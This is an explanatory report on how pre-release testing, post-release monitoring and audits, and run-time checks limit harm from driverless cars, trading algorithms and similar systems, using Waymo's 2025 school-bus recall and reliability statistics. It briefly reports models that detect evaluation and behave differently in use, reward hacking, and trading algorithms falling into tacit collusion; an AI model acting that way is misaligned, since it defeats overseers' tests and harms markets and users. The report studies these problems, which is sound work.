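# Testing before release, auditing after release and run-time checks: how far they reduce harm from trading, driving and other algorithms

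## What are the three kinds of check, and what would show that they work?

Software now drives taxis, sends orders to stock exchanges, answers medical questions and sorts job applications, often with nobody approving each step. The organisations that run it have three broad ways to prevent harm: they can test it before release, monitor and audit it afterwards, and have a separate component check each action as it happens.

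Pre-deployment testing is any trial of a system before it is released to real users, markets or roads, for instance in simulation or on a closed course. In post-deployment monitoring, the operator or a regulator continually collects data on how the released system behaves. In an audit, also done after release, the operator's own staff or an outsider examines the system in a structured way against stated criteria. A run-time layer is a separate component that checks the main algorithm's inputs or actions during use and can block, change or stop them. Many operators also use phased release, introducing a new version in small, watched steps before full use.

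### One update, from testing to the street

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, outlines how it approves new driving software. It assesses each candidate release against twelve criteria. For one of them, engineers use simulation, test drives and past operation to predict the new version's collisions per million miles. They compare the prediction with a human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions, and with earlier releases to find regressions, which are faults an update introduces into behaviour that used to be correct. Another criterion covers traffic rules. Each method has an owner who writes a report. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also sets how fast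 the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles it may drive and in which cities. After launch, a Field Safety team watches for new hazards and can suspend the service.

Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 had a fault that surfaced only on the road. The company described it to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

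Waymo rolled the release out broadly in mid-September. On 22 September its field monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed the extended stop arm. Engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and after validation Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided on a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. About six weeks passed between the first known event and the first repaired car. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at roughly two million miles a week that autumn, so the fleet drove something like 12 million miles with the fault in those six weeks.

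Run-time checks played little part in this case. Waymo pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding people and collisions kept working throughout. Those systems protect against hitting a child, but they would not hold a car in place when the road ahead was clear.

Run-time checks are easier to see in trading, because the law prescribes them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), whose UK text the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps in its handbook, requires an investment firm to test a substantial change to a trading algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems before release. The firm must also check that the new version works with the exchange's order-matching system, and someone designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must then set limits on the algorithm's orders, positions and venues.

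From then on, orders must pass pre-trade controls, which automatically block an order before it reaches the market if, for example, its price is outside a set band. After a set number of repeated executions, the system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The firm must also have a kill switch that cancels all its open orders at once. The trader in charge monitors the algorithm in real time, and so do risk staff who do not report to that trader. Once a year, the risk staff write a validation report, which the firm's internal auditors examine.

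In both industries, the company that runs the algorithm also runs nearly all the checks on it. In the Waymo case, NHTSA, an outside regulator, did not open its investigation until 17 October 2025, more than three weeks after the first citation.

### Why a learned system needs all three

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, define machine learning as computational learning from data, without the usual programming by human experts. A reviewer therefore can't look up the rule that makes a car wait, as they could in principle in a conventional program. Testers have to try the system and see what it does, and they can only try a sample of the situations it will meet.

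Tests before release also mostly happen in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in use. A system can also become less accurate after release because the data or setting changes, which is called drift. Monitoring is the obvious way to address these problems, but Rao and colleagues found that validated methods for it are still at an early stage.

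Updates also limit what testing can show, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The feature that misfired at school buses was older than the August release but had not caused this behaviour before. A run-time layer has an advantage here because it checks each action, whichever version produced it, provided someone can specify in advance which actions are not allowed.

Failures also differ in kind, and a check that is good at finding one kind may be useless against another.

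- **Coding error.** The engineers wrote something other than what they meant, such as an order size in the wrong unit. Repeatable tests are good at finding this.
- **Wrong objective.** The software does what its makers specified, and the specification is at fault. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe "reward hacking", in which a system that learns by trial and error exploits a badly specified goal in unsafe ways. A tester who marks the system against that same goal will pass it.
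- **Unfamiliar conditions.** The system meets something that its training and tests did not cover. Qi and colleagues warn that a system trained only on logged data may become unpredictable when the real setting departs even slightly from those logs.
- **Interaction.** Each system works as its owner wants, and the harm arises only when several of them meet. Azzutti and colleagues give the example of trading algorithms that settle into tacit collusion without any human intending it. One firm's test environment does not contain its rivals' algorithms and its pre-trade controls see only its own orders, so this kind of harm is mostly visible to exchanges and regulators.

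Real cases can fit more than one of the four kinds. Waymo's repair stopped the software from ranking "do not obstruct" above "wait for the school bus", which makes the fault look like a wrong objective. But that ranking had done no known harm until an update to another part of the software triggered the fault. Deliberate misuse, which Waymo's engineers count as a separate hazard, fits none of the four kinds and matters a good deal for language models.

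### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Any check that sorts actions into harmful and harmless can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags.

Take a run-time layer with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and put it in front of 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. It stops 95 of the harmful ones and lets 5 through. It also blocks 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000 harmless actions. Only one blocked action in 54 deserved it. In general, if *h* is the share of all actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

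share of blocked actions that are harmful = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

The result of that formula depends mostly on *h*, the share of actions that are harmful. If 1% of actions were harmful instead of 0.01%, the same layer would stop 9,500 harmful actions and about 4,950 harmless ones, so nearly two blocks in three would be right. A developer who tests a layer on a set that is half attacks will therefore overestimate how often its blocks will be right in ordinary use.

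This matters because people often make the final decision on a blocked action. The trading regulation lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have stopped, in exceptional circumstances and if its risk function approves. Suppose that reviewers, who see about 53 false alarms for every real one, approve a tenth of the harmful actions that were blocked. Another 9 or 10 harmful actions then get through, and the effective miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

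False alarms can also do harm. A car that brakes for no reason on a fast road is a hazard, and one of Waymo's twelve criteria sets target rates for improper stops, slowings and strandings. An operator can usually lower the miss rate by accepting more false alarms, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

The miss rate is harder to measure than the rate of wrongful blocks. A reviewer can count wrongful blocks by checking the layer's log, which records everything it blocked. Misses look like ordinary traffic, so counting them requires a second source, such as complaints, a hand-checked sample or planted test cases.

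### What counts as evidence that harm fell

Even a well-measured miss rate doesn't show how much harm a check prevents, because other checks may stop some of the same orders. Suppose a check catches 95% of 100 harmful orders, but the exchange would have rejected 60 of them anyway. If the check also catches 95% of the remaining 40, it prevents 38 harmful trades. It prevents fewer if the two checks tend to miss the same orders.

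What a reader needs is the rate of harm per unit of exposure, with the measure and without it. Exposure is the amount of use over which somebody counts failures, in miles, orders or conversations. The reduction is then

1 − (harm with the measure ÷ exposure with it) / (harm without the measure ÷ exposure without it).

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that raw counts mislead because a system that drives more miles or serves more people has more chances to fail. They add that the outcome, operating conditions and comparison group must all match the claim. NHTSA's crash reports, for instance, contain no exposure figures, so the regulator can use them to spot a problem but not to rank companies by risk.

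Exposure to the school-bus fault would be much better measured in encounters with a stopped bus than in miles, since a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus. Favarò and colleagues list success per encounter among the measures that Waymo may use for traffic rules. The choice of unit makes a large difference here because the August release reached most of the fleet just as the American school year was starting. Some rise in incidents per mile was therefore likely with or without the new software.

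Studies of these measures use a few designs, which the table ranks by how well each can show whether a particular check lowered harm.

| Design | What the researcher compares | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Vehicles, users or firms with and without the measure, assigned at random over the same period | That the measure caused the difference | Rare harms demand enormous exposure |
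| Before-and-after comparison | The same operation before and after the measure arrives | That harm fell at about the right time | Other things change at the same time |
| Comparison with a human benchmark | The system's harm rate and that of people | Whether the whole system does better than people | No information on what any one check contributed |
| Supervisory review | Firms' practices and the rules | Whether firms have the measure and how well they run it | Usually no harm rate |
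| Single case | One failure or near miss, in detail | How harm came about, and that a check can fail | No rate at all |

The order would change with the question. A well-documented single case is better than any experiment for working out why a check failed. Experiments can also be practical to run. For example, an operator that already releases updates in steps could randomly choose which cars get the new version first, which would give it a comparison group with almost no extra work.

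Waymo's repair shows a problem with before-and-after comparisons. The same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even a clear drop in incidents would not show which change had worked.

Comparisons with human drivers can miss a specific defect when the average result is good. Lin and colleagues cite a Waymo analysis of 7.14 million driverless miles that compared crash outcomes with human ones. They regard such work as stronger than raw incident counts, though it depends on matching the roads and conditions, and on data that the operator holds. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement that Axios published in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure could be accurate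 even though the cars were also passing school buses illegally.

### A check carried out and a harm prevented

Much of the published evidence is about whether a measure was carried out, which is easier to establish than whether harm fell. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission and publish independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. A published audit proves that the audit took place, but Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct* that the law does not require an employer to correct or drop a tool found to be biased.

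The school-bus recall has the same gap. By 17 November 2025 Waymo had installed the repair in every affected vehicle. Incidents continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating some of them, including two from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after the month in which Waymo said it had finished the repairs, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

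St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reported that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo said that it had received no school-bus citation since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a camera or an officer being there to see the car. To tell whether the repair worked, we would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed. Waymo gave neither figure in its recall report.

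## How much testing is needed to show that failures are rare?

A system that fails once in every 1,000 runs on average still has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without failing, so a clean test of that length doesn't rule out that failure rate. To rule out a given rate, a tester needs enough clean runs that a system with that rate would almost certainly have failed at least once.

### The 3/r rule

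Let *r* be the chance of failure in one trial, where a trial can be an order, a conversation or a mile. If trials are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to exp(−*rn*). The tester wants that chance to be 5% or less:

exp(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

To show with 95% confidence that an algorithm takes a harmful action less than once in a million times, a tester needs about 3 million trials with no harmful actions. The 95% means that a system that fails exactly once in a million times would pass this test only 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that the system is safe.

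Three million trials are easy to run for software on a server, but somebody has to decide whether each output was harmful, which takes more than 8,000 hours at ten seconds per output. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses a fifth of the harmful outputs, the tester needs 3.75 million trials with no harm detected to support the same claim.

For cars, the difficulty is driving enough test miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet, at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for autumn 2025, would need a little over two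 and a half years. But that fleet is already carrying passengers, so this evidence comes after release.

The test is also hard to pass for a car that is only somewhat safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate when failures do happen, or to show that the rate is 20% lower than the human one.

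| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no failure, to match it | Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Crashes are common enough for a large fleet to measure their rate, but deaths are too rare for any test before release to do so. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

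### What one failure costs

A test that allows one failure must be long enough that, if the failure rate were *r*, the chance of seeing at most one failure would be 5% or less. For a test of length *n*, that chance is exp(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*), which falls to 5% at *n* ≈ 4.74/*r*. A test that allows two failures needs *n* ≈ 6.3/*r*. For road deaths, the required distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one and 578 million with two.

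These figures hold only if the tester fixes the length of the test beforehand. Suppose a company plans a test of length 3/*r*, has one failure and then extends the test to 4.74/*r*. It has given itself two chances to pass, so a system failing at exactly the rate *r* passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

### Where testing runs out

The most commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Human drivers' death rate, converted to hours at 25 mph, is about 270 in a billion hours, so it is easier to show by testing that a car meets the human standard. Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that aircraft and similar systems meet their requirement.

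In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy under test would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114 years.

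They also examined ways around the problem, such as extrapolating from the bugs that engineers had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together in about three runs in a trillion. But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if they failed independently. A tester who ran them for 100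 years would probably never see a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer updates a prior belief on the test results. If the observer has no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can arrive at a 50% chance of surviving another million only by more or less believing the system was that reliable before the test.

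Fixing bugs during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In test data from one command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

### Letting earlier evidence count

The 3/*r* rule ignores everything engineers learned about a car's safety before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal *ε*. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

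If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts probability *θ* exactly on the goal and the rest just above *p*, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Bayes' rule then gives the number of clean trials needed for a final confidence *c*:

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that a car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who starts at 95% needs no testing.

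So the result depends almost entirely on whether the 90% is justified. A firm might cite its record to justify it. By another formula from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion who sees a development method succeed ten times out of ten should give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. But this requires knowing that all ten earlier products met the goal. If the goal is to be 100 times better than human drivers, the 3/*r* rule requires about 27 billion failure-free miles per product.

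Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence is better drawn from a simple backup system without machine learning that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this backup by conventional methods. It is a reasonable answer to the failures it covers, but it helps much less with failures that only the learned part of the system could avoid.

With a strong prior, a single failure also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. To support a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor who starts at 90% needs about 186 million miles with no deaths, but 3.88 billion with one. This is because the assessor's statement allows for the possibility that a good car is almost perfect. A death in such a car would be so unlikely that one death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

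### Making danger more frequent in simulation

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but the tester needs just as many if dangerous situations are just as rare in the simulation. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by making dangerous situations more frequent, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this.

1. From recordings of real traffic, estimate how often each situation *x* occurs. Call this *p*(*x*).
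2. Choose a harsher mix, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous situations are more common.
3. Draw *n* situations from *q*, run the car through each, and record *I*(*x*) = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each result by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, and take the average:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million trips. In simulation, the tester makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips. Out of 10,000 simulated trips, about 5,000 include a cut-in and about 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one per million. It would have taken 50 million trips in natural traffic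 to produce 50 crashes, 5,000 times as many as in the simulation.

The estimate is correct on average only if *q* gives some chance to every situation that could cause a crash. Suppose a child also runs out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the child one time in ten. The true crash rate is then two per million trips. If the simulator contains no children, the estimate stays at one per million however long the test runs.

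The method also measures crashes in ordinary traffic poorly, because it speeds up testing only for the dangers that the tester made more frequent. In this example, a trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, so a single crash on such a trip would raise the estimate from 1 per million to about 200 per million. Far more often, the test would contain no such crash and the estimate would leave out that risk.

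### How much faster, and how far to trust it

In real traffic, a situation is a long sequence of moves by many vehicles, and its weight is the product of one ratio for every move. If the tester alters many moves, the weights vary so much that a few runs largely determine the average. Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this by altering very few moves in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a neural network to choose when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, and with what probability, while all the other vehicles drove naturally. Training worked only after they removed the moments when no crash was possible, which made up more than 99% of the data.

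On a simulated two-lane highway, testing in natural traffic took 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Accelerated testing took about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Across all the highway simulations, the speed-up ranged from about 940 to 2,300 times. When a real car drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, accelerated testing reached the same precision after 156 and 117 runs. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million, and the estimated speed-up was around 100,000 times.

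The highway result is the better supported of the two, because Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million episodes in natural simulated traffic for comparison. The car crashed in 0.3% of accelerated episodes and in about 1.6 per 10 million natural ones. After reweighting, the two rates agreed, which confirms the mathematics. But both figures come from the same simulator, so the comparison can't show whether the simulator resembles a real road.

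Work since then has tried to make simulated traffic more complete. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) released *TeraSim*, an open-source simulator that adds hazards such as construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. Each moving hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability that the tester can set from real crash data. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used TeraSim to estimate the crash rate of an open-source driving system. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the drivers' rate of inattention to those same records, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match with independent data would be.

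The simulations still leave out a lot. Feng and colleagues covered moving objects and road layout, and left weather, signs and temporary changes to the road for later. Liu and colleagues bypassed the car's perception software and gave the driving system the exact position of everything around it, so their test would not detect a failure to see a pedestrian in low sun.

### When the trials differ from use, or repeat each other

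Real trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a failure rate measured in one environment does not apply in another, and that nobody knew how to convert between them. If the situation that triggers a harmful action is ten times as common among customers as in the test, 3 million clean trials support a claim no stronger than one failure in 100,000. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test made up mainly of unusual dangers would also be unrepresentative.

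Test results may not be independent, and testers can easily miss this. Running 30,000 different prompts 100 times each gives 3 million results. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, only 30,000 of them carry information, and they support a claim of one failure in 10,000 rather than one in a million. Most real cases lie in between. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent. In its analysis, failures in a row require more further testing than the same number of scattered failures.

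### Why each update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Miles driven before an update are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the assessor trusts the change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix.

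Zhao and colleagues calculate how much road testing version B needs after version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs none. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what A needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that A had met the engineering goal and has only the vaguer belief that B is no worse than A. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

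At two million miles a week, driving 19 million miles takes more than nine weeks, and driving 170 million takes more than a year and a half. Waymo began installing the school-bus repair eleven weeks after its August 2025 software release, so even a very trusting assessor would barely have finished assessing that version before Waymo began replacing it.

Updates are less of a problem for simulated tests, because an operator can rerun 91,000 episodes on every new version. But a rerun detects only the failures that the tester chose to count. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the August release could have passed a test that counted only crashes.

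## Do tests of self-driving cars before release predict how they behave on the road?

No published study appears to compare a driverless car's test scores with its crash rate after release. Detailed test results exist for open-source driving software that has no comparable road record, and Waymo, which has a long road record, publishes few of its test results.

### From a recording to a city street

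Developers often start with replay, feeding the new software sensor recordings from an earlier drive to see what it would have done. The people in the recording can't react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind drives into it because its driver can't respond, so the collision is not evidence that the new software is unsafe. Developers therefore also simulate how other road users would have responded. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained drivers on board, and includes collisions that simulation suggests would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The Waymo car ran into a vehicle ahead only once, in a simulated collision after another driver cut in and immediately braked.

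Scenario tests put the software in a situation the tester has chosen. An engineer might have a pedestrian step out 15 metres ahead, then vary the distance and the speed. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Results like these depend on which scenarios the tester picks. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tested a program that had learned by imitating human drivers. The program still drove smoothly in scenarios derived from real crashes, but it crashed far more often than in ordinary traffic.

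Closed-course tests require a real car to sense its surroundings, brake and steer. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving feature against a dummy child and a dummy car, each mounted on a flat robotic platform that a car can drive over. The Tesla passed all five cases with each dummy. But a car that fails a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of passing all ten cases, so a trial this short can reveal only large defects.

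Supervised road tests add real traffic, but a trained driver can take over, so the crash record partly reflects the driver's skill. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that supervised cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers. Driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

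Phased release limits how many people a bad version can hurt. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Human drivers in Phoenix have about 4.6 police-reported crashes per million miles, so they would average about a third of a crash over 74,000 miles. A first year without a crash could therefore show very little about whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers.

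A safety case combines all these results into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Waymo's covers hazards from the car's architecture, driving behaviour and daily operation. UL 4600, an industry standard, gives assessors a method for judging such arguments. Writing the argument down exposes its assumptions, such as the assumption that the simulator resembles real streets. However, developers largely keep the details of their test protocols private, as Liu and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't test most of those assumptions.

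### The Michigan assessment

Liu's team, mostly at the University of Michigan, wants outside testers to examine driverless cars without needing access to their software. In October 2026 the team published an assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which it had tested in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test town. The car drove by day, in good weather, at up to 30 mph.

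The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for people and has 14 situations, which cover the types of collision that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. For the situation where another car cuts in, the researchers took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake at each distance and speed, and graded the danger by how rarely human drivers brake that hard. They then drew extra cases from the most dangerous combinations of distance and speed. The car drove each case three times, and any collision meant it failed the whole competency.

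| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision | October 2026 | May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Following a car | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts over | 51 | 71% | Fail | Fail |
| Other car turns left across the path | 99 | 56% | Fail | Fail |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail | Pass |
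| Other car turns right | 72 | 3% | Fail | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian uses a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail | Pass |
| Other car joins the roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail | Fail |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

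Autoware passed six of the 14. The percentages overstate how often it would crash in each situation on a real road, because the researchers chose many hard cases. But they are more useful than the verdicts, which were the same for seven collisions in 273 left turns and 78 in 99 encounters with a pedestrian. They also help engineers find the cause of the collisions. For example, when another car joined the roundabout, Autoware usually reacted in time but hardly braked.

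A car can pass the test without driving well, because only a collision counts as a failure. At the traffic light, Autoware always decided correctly whether to stop or go, but all 98 of its stops ended beyond the stop line, by a median of 97 cm. It also drove past a stopped car with 24 cm to spare.

Liu and colleagues' May 2025 version of the study also reported six passes, but four of the 14 verdicts have since changed. The researchers changed the number of cases for three of those four, which may be part of the reason. The fourth, the roundabout merge, had 40 cases both times, but Autoware went from no failures to collisions in 7% of runs. A regulator would need to know what caused that change before using the test to license self-driving systems.

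### A thousand times worse than people, or two thousand?

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole laps of the town. From about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. That is about a thousand times the human rate in Michigan's records.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had written a scenario to test. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a car that had edged in, and then got stuck. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped mid-turn to yield to a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

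In the earlier TeraSim study, Sun and colleagues estimated that the same software had 0.00416 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the difference between 2,000 times and 1,000 times comes from the human benchmark. The newer crash estimate is 28% lower, and the Michigan benchmark it is compared with is 61% higher, at 3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86. Against the Michigan benchmark, the earlier estimate would have been about 1,400 times the human rate.

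Sun and colleagues gave no source for their 1.86. It almost exactly matches the 5.93 million crashes that US police recorded in 2022 divided by the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove. That counts each crash once, although most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A single car's crash rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, which was 3.3 per million miles. The Michigan benchmark may have the same problem, since its unit is also crashes per mile. If so, Autoware is several hundred times worse than a human driver, which is still far too unsafe for a driverless service.

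Nobody can check the 0.00301 estimate against real traffic, because no driverless Autoware fleet has published mileage. The estimate also assumes perfect perception, since the test bypassed the perception software. The researchers repeated some laps with a real Lincoln on the test track and saw similar crashes. That supports the simulation of steering and braking, but the other cars were still virtual and came from the same traffic model.

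### Waymo's road record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

Waymo also reports that the 94.8% reduction in serious crashes amounts to 55 fewer crashes, so about 58 were expected (55/0.948) and 3 occurred. The city figures imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If crashes occur independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives 80 observed against 437 expected, and a reduction of 77% to 85%.

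These ranges account only for chance variation in the number of crashes and treat the benchmark as exact. The number of serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it has the police report. With three more serious crashes, the benchmark would be about 10 times Waymo's figure instead of about 19 times, but the reduction would still be 90%.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, which avoids the mismatch in the TeraSim comparison. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82%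 reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those comparisons.

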